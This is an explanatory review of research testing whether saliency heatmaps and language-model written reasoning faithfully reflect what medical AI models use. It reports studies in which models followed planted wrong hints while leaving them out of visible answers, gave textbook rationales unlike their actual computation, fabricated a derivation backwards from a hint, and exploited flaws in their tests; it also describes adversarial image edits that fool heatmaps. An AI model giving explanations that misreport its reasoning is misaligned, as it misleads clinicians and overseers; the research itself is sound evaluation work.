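A radiologist's outline cannot show whether the pneumonia classifier used the opacity or the bedside marker. An engineer can find out more by changing the image or the model and checking how the score and heatmap respond. She can scramble the numbers the model learned in training, which should change the heatmap. She can also alter the film too slightly for anyone to see, and if the score stays the same, the heatmap should too. Or she can train a model to depend on a marker she added to the images and check whether the heatmap highlights it.

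### Scrambling what the model learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test replaces a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. If the heatmap looks the same afterwards, it cannot reflect what the network learned.

They illustrate this with a model of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient map is the pair of weights. If a trained model gives an opacity a weight of 3 and a bedside marker a weight of 0, its map is (3, 0). Replacing the weights with random values, such as 0.4 and −1.2, changes the map to (0.4, −1.2). A method that only traced the sharp edges in a film would draw the same picture for both models. Radiologists might still like the result, since ribs, hearts and opacities all have edges.

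Researchers can randomise the network's weights all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer back towards the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes a companion test, in which researchers train a second model on the same images with shuffled labels and check that its maps differ from the original model's. Passing either test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change completely with the weights and still mark the wrong places.

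### Eight methods on two sets of chest films

Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied the randomisation test and three other criteria to chest radiographs in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; journal version 2021). They used 10,675 images from a pneumothorax dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset.

The eight methods included Grad-CAM, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad and Smooth Integrated Gradients average the maps from several slightly altered copies of a film. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. XRAI builds its map from regions instead of single pixels.

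1. **Location.** The map had to match the radiologists' outlines or boxes better than an "average mask" did. The researchers made this mask by averaging the outlines from other films, so it was the same for every patient.
2. **Randomisation.** After the researchers scrambled the network, its map had to resemble the original map less than the maps of two different films resemble each other.
3. **Repeatability.** Two networks of the same design, trained separately, had to produce similar maps.
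4. **Reproducibility.** Two networks of different designs had to produce similar maps.

The last three criteria rely on the structural similarity index, which is 0 for images with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. Repeatability and reproducibility required a similarity above 0.5. The table shows the films on which each method passed.

| Method | Location | Randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
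|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, SmoothGrad, Smooth Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

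Every method failed at least one criterion on each set of films. Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with networks trained to locate disease. Only XRAI's repeatability on the pneumonia films met that stricter standard.

XRAI was the best of the eight methods at locating disease. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.22 for pneumothorax and 0.52 for pneumonia, compared with 0.14 and 0.47 for the average mask and 0.40 and 0.60 for the specialised networks. A hospital that chose a method by how well its maps matched radiologists' outlines would therefore have picked XRAI, even though it was one of the two methods that failed the randomisation test on both sets.

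Of the four criteria, only randomisation tests faithfulness directly, and Grad-CAM and both guided methods passed it on both sets. Two networks trained separately may rely on different features, in which case faithful maps of them should differ, and Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree. They also point out that much of a chest tube, which a model can use as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, may lie outside the outlined area. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using heatmaps to locate disease than against using them to explain a model.

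Those passes are puzzling, because the 2018 work had found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's weights. Other results conflict too. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) tested saliency maps on musculoskeletal images and found that XRAI and Integrated Gradients passed, though again no method met all four criteria.

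The test itself may be part of the explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how the random weights are drawn. If a vendor reports that its heatmap method passed, a hospital should ask which network and images the vendor used and how it randomized the weights.

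### Changes too small to see

Arun and colleagues compared heatmaps across different networks. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) kept each network fixed and changed the radiographs. They used nearly all of their 191,229 chest radiographs to train and tune the models, and only 202 to test them. They repeated the work on 7,022 brain MRI images and reported similar conclusions.

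They first searched for tiny pixel changes that would reverse the model's prediction but leave the heatmap almost the same. On one film, the predicted probability of partial lung collapse fell from 67% to 2%, while the map changed little. Across the test set, the models' scores for separating sick from healthy patients fell from 0.88 to 0.05 or less, where 0.5 is chance. The average similarity between the original and new maps still ranged from 0.76 to 0.88.

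The second search instead kept the prediction steady and pushed the heatmap towards a square in the top right corner of the film. The models' performance stayed at 0.88, and the new maps resembled the target square more than they resembled the original maps.

For each experiment, Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between how much the prediction changed and how much the heatmap changed. A heatmap that followed the model closely would have a correlation near 1. The highest values were 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second.

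These low correlations are partly due to the study's design, because the researchers searched for images on which the prediction and heatmap would diverge. The study proves that such images exist and that a malicious person could make them, but it doesn't measure how often the prediction and heatmap diverge on ordinary films.

The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without access to its inner workings. They used three models of their own to alter films, then ran the prototype on the altered films. Its performance on four findings fell by 8.6%, while the similarity between its maps stayed above 0.88. This is weaker evidence than the laboratory result, because we would expect a map to change less when the predictions change less.

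Two doctors then tried to identify the altered film in each of 270 pairs. The one with 15 years' experience in chest imaging was right 121 times (44.8%), and the one with two years' experience was right 63 times (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that experience may help people spot the changes, but guessing would give about 135 correct answers, so the more experienced reader did no better than chance. The other reader's score is too low to be explained by guessing. He may have noticed a difference but mistaken the original for the altered film, which would mean he could see the changes.

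### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary network has learned, so it is hard to judge whether its heatmap is correct. Researchers address this by planting a shortcut in the images they use to train a network.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, demonstrates this with photographs. The training pictures of cars have a white square in one corner, and the model learns that the square means "car". When the square is present, the hottest point falls in that corner in every picture for Grad-CAM and in 96% of pictures for a gradient map. When the square is absent, Grad-CAM still marks the empty corner in 92% of pictures and the gradient map in 56%. The corner does matter to this model, but someone who didn't know about the square would see blank background highlighted and have to guess why.

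Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that person's position. They took hand radiographs sorted by bone age and added a hospital tag, "MGH", to all the films from children before puberty. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They also used knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to new images switched the answer to the matching category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

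The next table gives the structural similarity between maps in the hand-tag experiment.

| Maps compared | Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged film, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged film, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model's and sound model's maps of an untagged film | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

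The top row shows that the maps could reveal the tag to someone who had tagged films and knew what to look for. The middle row shows false alarms, since the maps also tended to mark the tag when the model did not use it. Guided backpropagation was best at revealing the tag but also produced the most false alarms.

For untagged films, three of the methods gave clearly different maps for the two models. That difference would not help an engineer much, because she has only one model. Arun and colleagues also found that the same three methods gave maps with similarities below 0.5 even for two networks trained on the same films. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

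Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag". When the researchers named each concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

In one test, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. When the model relied on a shortcut, people who saw no explanation gave it a median rating of 4. People who saw an explanation but weren't warned about shortcuts gave it a median of 3, whichever explanation they saw, so they had doubts but did not reject it. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2.

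*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be able to detect the shortcut.

### How heatmaps helped expose the COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could recognise COVID-19 on chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they learned. The 408 positive films came from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and the 112,120 negative films from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to identify COVID-19.

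The networks did well on new films from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from Spain. The researchers then made heatmaps with a method related to Integrated Gradients. Some of the heat was over the lungs, but much of it was over the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the shoulders.

They also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative films to look positive and positive films to look negative. It changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed the letters and changed the brightness at the edges.

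DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letter markers between a positive and a negative film and reran the classifier. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

- The negative film gained the marker from the positive one, and its log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of the random patches raised them more.
- The positive film's log-odds fell by 5.63, and none of the random patches lowered them as much.
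- In another negative film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive films. The log-odds rose by 6.57.

DeGrave and colleagues had reasons to be suspicious before they made a heatmap. They knew that the positive and negative films came from different places, and they had seen the networks fail elsewhere. The markers were also small, visible and present in the films they examined. The unwarned participants in the 2022 study had no such clues, and an engineer who looked only at untagged films would not have seen the tag. DeGrave and colleagues then used the heatmaps to form guesses, which they tested by editing the films.

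Their study cannot show how many shortcuts the heatmaps missed, because nobody had a complete list of them. Adebayo and colleagues could count the misses because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. Together, the two studies support using heatmaps to investigate a suspected shortcut, but not treating a heatmap that shows no shortcut as proof that the model is sound.

Editing the image also protects against false alarms about shortcuts. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports gradient maps that marked heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, and describes these as possible shortcuts. A sound model's map can mark such features too, so someone would have to remove the wires from the image and rerun the model to find out whether it relies on them.

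Testing at another hospital isn't a complete safeguard either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If one of these is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a model can use the same shortcut at both and still appear to pass.

### When the altered image is unlike anything in training

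If an engineer covers an opacity with a black square and the pneumonia score drops sharply, the cause could be the loss of the opacity or the square itself, because the network never saw a black square in training. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) shows that replacing an unimportant part of the background with random noise can lower a classifier's score. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common tests of this kind often could not separate real attribution maps from randomly generated ones.

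One way to make altered images familiar to a network is to remove the highest-ranked pixels from every image and train a new network on the results. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes this approach, called Remove and Retrain. It takes a lot of computing, and it tests a new network instead of the one the hospital uses. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal information about the object, so the new network may still recognise it.

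In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared several gentler ways of removing evidence from an image. They used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches, starting with those each heatmap ranked most important, and averaged the model's confidence over the removals. If a heatmap is faithful, confidence should drop early, giving a low average.

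Painting patches black in Grad-CAM's order gave an average of 0.347, almost the same as 0.355 for a random order. Attention masking makes the transformer ignore a patch without changing any pixel values. With this method, Grad-CAM's order averaged 0.336, compared with 0.512 for a random order. The black patches had disrupted the model so much that it hardly mattered which parts of the scan they covered.

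Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of heatmap methods depends strongly on the removal technique. Their evidence for this is weaker for the two best methods, whose scores were so close that their order could be due to chance. The model was also right for only 57% of the test scans, and attention masking works only for transformers.

Another technique, ROAD, fills in the removed pixels from their neighbours. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, used it on 1,345 mammogram views that showed cancer. In 94% to 99% of them, removing the highest-ranked pixels first lowered the score more than removing the lowest-ranked first. This would happen about half the time with an uninformative map, so these heatmaps did carry information about what the classifiers used.

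Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on or near the cancer in 58% of views of less dense breasts but only 44% of views of dense ones. To find out whether the maps or the classifiers were at fault, Jaheen filled in each cancer from the surrounding tissue and compared how much the classifiers' scores dropped with the drop from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so the poorer maps partly reflected a real weakness in them. Differences in the types of cancer also explained much of the gap. The study used one collection of digitised films, and a radiologist had already found every lesion in it.

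Training a model to produce maps with more heat on the lesion would not fix such a weakness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites a brain-scan collection in which earlier researchers predicted tumour type from information outside the tumour. If a model did this, a faithful map would have to mark areas outside the tumour.

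Realistic edits offer another way around the objection. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a normal chest film. The researchers discarded films that readers judged unrealistic or that showed an unintended disease. They then measured how much each prediction changed. If adding one disease raises the score for another by more than their normal overlap in patients would justify, the model may be using a shortcut. The test needs no heatmap, though *RoentMod* also uses heatmaps to check whether the added disease caused the change. Adding diseases would not reveal whether a model depends on the bedside marker; testing that would require a separate edit.

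### Looking for features inside the network

Recent work also examines the numbers inside the network. At any layer, a network represents an image, or part of one, as a long list of numbers, x, most of which mean nothing to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that rewrites this list as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

The patterns d are the same for every image, and the amounts f vary. There are many more patterns than numbers in x, but training forces nearly all the amounts to be zero for any one image. This encourages each pattern, or feature, to stand for one recognisable thing.

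Suppose one feature is active only on films with a bedside marker. An engineer could set that feature to zero without changing the film, then run the rest of the network. If the pneumonia score fell from 0.82 to 0.30, the classifier had been using the marker.

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied the technique to Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports. The most active features for masses and suspicious calcifications often lined up with the image regions that showed them. Other features pointed to confounding factors in the model's decisions. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses about 16,000 features from one layer of MedGemma, a medical model that handles text and images, to study why rephrasing a question can flip the model's answer. Only about 77 features are active at a time, and together they reproduce 99.46% of the variation in the layer's activations.

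Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. They used a language model to describe what each feature represented. A short list of named features would be far easier for a clinician to read than thousands of raw numbers.

The features' names are interpretations, however, and need checking. As with the linear probe in the knee study, good performance from ten features also doesn't show that an existing classifier uses them. Switching a feature off tests this more directly but, like black squares, can put the network into a state that no real film would produce.

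## Tests of whether written reasoning drives the answer

Researchers can test a language model's written reasoning in a similar way to a heatmap. They can delete the evidence the reasoning cites, plant a misleading hint, edit the reasoning itself or change numbers inside the model, and then see whether the answer changes.

### How a sound rationale can misreport its source

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, basing each on all the text so far. If it writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can therefore affect the answer. But the model can also still use the original question, and may be able to get the answer directly from that. A rationale that it writes after the answer cannot have affected the answer.

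The model learned from textbooks and other human writing, so it can produce the standard reasons for a diagnosis regardless of how it reached that diagnosis.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers examined the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined addition with a stored pattern for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits from column to column, as schools teach. That method is correct, so a reader checking the explanation would have found no mistake.

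Barez and colleagues think such mismatches are common because a language model runs many calculations in parallel, while its prose describes one sequence of steps. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models. They consider written reasoning faithful only if changing a step can affect the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the stated reasons, and the text omits nothing critical. They also look for sound logic but don't strictly require it, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would itself be unsound.

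### Deleting the evidence a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The companies behind all three models have since released newer ones.

Each model answered in up to five steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted phrase in the question with the word "REDACTED" and asked the model to answer again. They repeated this for every step.

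| Model | Redactions that changed the answer | Redactions that made a right answer wrong | Redactions that made a wrong answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Across all 100 questions, redaction lowered every model's accuracy, by 2 percentage points for ChatGPT-5, 5 for Gemini and, according to the detailed results, 8 for Claude. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, which suggests that the models had not relied on them. But the two right-hand columns cover very different numbers of questions, and ChatGPT-5's 31% comes from the only eight it had answered wrongly.

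The experiment also changed the question rather than the written steps, blanking out evidence and rerunning the model from the start. It therefore tests whether the answer depends on the cited evidence, not whether writing the step affected the answer.

The paper's example shows why even that is hard to establish. A question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, and one of the model's steps cites "recurrent bacterial infections". After the researchers blanked out that phrase, the question's next sentence still said that the baby had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so an unchanged answer would not show that the infections were irrelevant to the model.

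### Planting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line to each question naming one option as the correct answer. When the line named a wrong option, the models usually chose it.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | None detected | 91% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% | 89% | 20% |
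| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | None detected | 87% | 13% |

This is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasoning than the redaction test. The same models had answered most of the questions correctly without the hint, so the hint caused most of the wrong answers. A rationale that gives only medical reasons for such an answer leaves out the main cause. Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them.

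None of the models mentioned a hint that named the right option, not even Claude. Claude may have mentioned hints mainly when they conflicted with the medical evidence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The hint in this test was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as an order. A more realistic test would use a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis. The researchers also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning and searched them for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they could have missed a subtler acknowledgement.

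Young's own results show that it matters which text researchers search. Many newer models write a long draft, called thinking, before the answer users see. Young gave 12 openly available models 498 general-knowledge and science questions with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, individual models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the drafts but only about 28.6% of the visible answers.

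Young concludes that models recognise a hint's influence but suppress mention of it in the answer. The answer might also omit the hint because it is shorter and leaves out most of the draft. In either case, a clinician who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. The results also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

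Another cue had almost no effect on the three commercial models. Afolabi and colleagues showed them worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different right answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. In an earlier study that Barez and colleagues describe, the same kind of cue reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned it. Results from one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

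### What doctors and lay readers could judge

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy, compared with 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. They also judged ChatGPT-5's replies the most complete and the least likely to cause harm.

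Lay people rated ChatGPT-5 and Claude almost equally trustworthy (3.98 and 3.91). They found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand, although physicians rated those replies lowest for accuracy and completeness. The ChatGPT-5 replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

The physicians saw only the finished text, so their ratings measure plausibility and medical quality, although the paper's abstract describes the physicians as assessing faithfulness. The groups were also small, and agreement among the raters was only moderate.

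### Removing concepts, and the newborn case

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 MedQA questions. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B.

Each model answered a question and cited clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score for a question is the number of concepts whose removal changed the answer, divided by the number of concepts cited.

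One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium during pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further tests would probably show. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, reasoning that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can impair the parathyroid glands.

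| Concept the model cited | Does it appear in the case as printed? | Answer after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Yes: small jaw, cleft palate | Same |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes: single large vessel | Different |
| Maternal substance use | Yes | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | No | Different |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Only as an answer option, "Low PTH" | Different |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the baby's facial features and the mother's substance use post hoc rationalisations.

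The average score across all models and questions was 23.3%, but the published scores for the six models average 25%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (21.2% versus 39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

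### When several reasons are each enough

A score of 23.3% doesn't show that the models ignored the other concepts. As with the sepsis models, removing one piece of evidence at a time can miss evidence that a model used, because the rest may be enough to produce the same answer.

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a question mentions at least two of fever, cough with sputum and a lung opacity. An easy question mentions all three, and the model cites all three. Removing any one leaves two, so no removal changes the answer and the explanation scores 0 out of 3. A harder question mentions only fever and an opacity, and the model cites both. Removing either one changes the answer, so the explanation scores 2 out of 2. The model uses the same rule and reports its evidence accurately both times, but the test makes the first explanation look worthless.

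Exam questions often contain such overlap because they describe a typical patient with several signs of the same disease. In the newborn case, the heart defect alone might have been enough for the model to answer DiGeorge syndrome. If so, removing the jaw and palate findings would have left the answer unchanged even if the model had used them.

Bolla and colleagues found lower scores on easier questions, as this account predicts. They classed questions as easy, medium or hard by how often the six models answered them correctly. MiniMax scored 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory because there were only 23 hard questions.

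The same pattern would appear if models recognised easy questions from training or used a simple shortcut. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bedi and colleagues that supports this explanation. When Bedi's team replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", every model's accuracy fell substantially. But the change also made the questions harder, because the models had to rule out every remaining option.

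Removing several concepts together would help separate the two explanations. If removing the jaw, palate and heart defect together changed the answer, but removing any one of them did not, the model probably used overlapping evidence. If removing all three still did not change the answer, the model may have relied on something it did not cite. Both research teams recommend testing combinations in future work. Measuring the probability the model assigns to its answer would also help, because a fall from 95% to 60% can matter even if the model still chooses the same option.

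### Changes that would have happened anyway

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Bolla and colleagues measured this by asking each question ten times. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in three ways while keeping the clinical details. The table compares how often the answer changed in each test.

| Model | Concept removed | Question reworded | Question simply repeated |
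|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For OpenBioLLM, removing a concept changed the answer about as often as removing nothing. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept did. The cited concepts seem to have had more influence on the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, which changed at least twice as often after a removal as after rewording.

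Random variation could also produce the correctness paradox. If removals had no effect, a model would still appear to respond to about 5% of them on a question it answers the same way 95% of the time, and to about 40% on a question it answers the same way 60% of the time. Models are more likely to be wrong on questions they answer inconsistently, so wrong answers would look more faithful. Bolla and colleagues found higher scores where answers were less consistent.

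The paper doesn't describe a control that repeated the question without removing anything and counted the changes. It also doesn't specify whether the removal test used the same amount of randomness as the ten repeats, so subtracting one column of the table from another would not give a reliable correction.

The newborn case shows why the control matters. The model inferred the diagnosis of DiGeorge syndrome, which doesn't appear in the printed case. If the researchers deleted nothing, the model gave two different answers to the same question. If they deleted the findings that suggest DiGeorge syndrome, they tested those findings, not the diagnosis. For hypoparathyroidism, they may have deleted the "Low PTH" option, which the model could then no longer choose. Of the three findings that do appear in the case, deleting one changed the answer.

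Another result is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. When a single model answered the same question twice, its two responses shared only 3% to 13% of their concepts. Much of the disagreement between models may therefore come from differences in wording, or from models naming different findings that each support the answer.

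### Scoring only the correct answers

Some studies measure faithfulness only for questions that a model answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) shows how this changes the result. The study used arithmetic problems, not medical ones, so that a program could calculate the right answer after every change.

Researchers changed a value in each problem and counted the response as faithful only if the model gave the correct new answer. They also designed a placebo edit that changed the wording but not the correct answer. In a medical version, researchers could compare how often the answer changes when they delete an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the appointment, and when they delete a finding the model cited.

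Let C be 1 if the model answered the original problem correctly and 0 if it did not, and let A be 1 if it responded correctly to the changed problem. The difference between the faithfulness score for correct answers and the score for all answers is

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov(A, C) is the covariance of A and C, which is positive if the two tend to occur together. GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of 1,000 problems correctly. Its score was 50.7% across all the problems but 58.1% for the ones it had answered correctly, so leaving out the others would have raised its score by 7.4 percentage points. The difference was positive for all four models that made mistakes, although for two of them it could have been due to chance.

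Bolla and colleagues found the reverse, with lower scores for correct answers. Both results can be right because the studies counted different things. Pan and Pan required the correct new answer, which a model is more likely to find on problems it handles well. Bolla and colleagues counted any change of answer, including a random one. In their data, leaving out incorrect answers would lower the average from 23.3% to 21.2%. Because leaving them out can raise or lower the score, researchers should say which answers they included.

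### The case against written reasoning, and its best defence

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning alone does not explain how a model reached its answer. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety claim depended on the written reasoning accurately describing what the model did. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, a result they checked by hand. Some of these papers describe diagnostic systems as transparent because the systems produce a rationale that follows clinical guidelines.

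Barez and colleagues consider written reasoning useful for communicating with people and monitoring models, and they don't want developers to remove it. But they want anyone who presents it as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the results.

Barez and colleagues accept that a doctor can benefit from a textbook justification even if the model did not use it, since she can check the findings in the patient. But they warn that such text can make her trust the model too much and can hide systematic errors.

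A stronger defence of written reasoning is that some tasks are too complex for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results. Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram, four times a day. The model writes that one dose is 270 mg and then gives the daily total as 1,080 mg. An engineer could change 270 to 720 in the model's text and let the model continue from there. If it gives 2,880 mg, it used the altered number. If it still gives 1,080 mg, it ignored or corrected that number.

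When a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, the text is part of the calculation and can reveal a good deal about it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which written reasoning revealed that models were exploiting flaws in their tests instead of doing the intended task. They agree that how faithfully the text reflects the calculation depends on the task. But they point out that some models solve more problems when they can write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the words themselves helped.

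This defence limits how much we can conclude from the medical tests. A capable model may recognise a typical exam case without working through any steps, so written reasoning may contribute little there. It could contribute more when a model must combine years of laboratory results or calculate a dose, but neither Afolabi and colleagues nor Bolla and colleagues tested such tasks.

Editing the reasoning is a more direct test than editing the question. But if an engineer inserts "the patient has no fever" and the diagnosis changes, the model may simply be following whatever text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) applies this kind of test to medical models that handle images and text, with controls for this effect. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) notes that a rationale can agree with the answer even when the model relied on a shortcut in the question.

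### Looking inside the model

Tests on a model's internal numbers could help show whether it used a concept together with others or not at all. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to divide those numbers into features, as they do for medical images. For example, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes a feature in the language model Gemma-2 that is active in sentences about positive antibody tests for infectious mononucleosis, and labels it with the name of the disease. To test whether the model uses such a feature, researchers have to switch it off.

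*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* did this with five open models and four sets of questions on mathematics, logic and general science (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

1. They had the model answer a question directly and recorded the features active at the point where it gave its answer.
2. They had it write out its reasoning before answering and recorded the active features at the same point.
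3. They identified the features that were active both times and removed them from the direct run.
4. They measured how much the probability of the answer fell: Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed).

Removing the shared features generally lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run. The direct answer and the written reasoning therefore drew on some of the same internal concepts, and those concepts affected the answer. But the amount of overlap between the two runs predicted the size of the effect poorly. Some of the important concepts never appeared in the written reasoning, so a test based only on the text could not have found them.

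Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, so they excluded those where the reasoning clearly mattered because it changed the answer. The experiment also tests whether the two runs share concepts, not whether the written sentences caused the answer.

Examining a model's internal calculations can also reveal how a hint works. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation ending in 4, but the researchers found from its internal calculations that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4. A test on the text alone could show that the hint changed the answer, but not how the model constructed the derivation.

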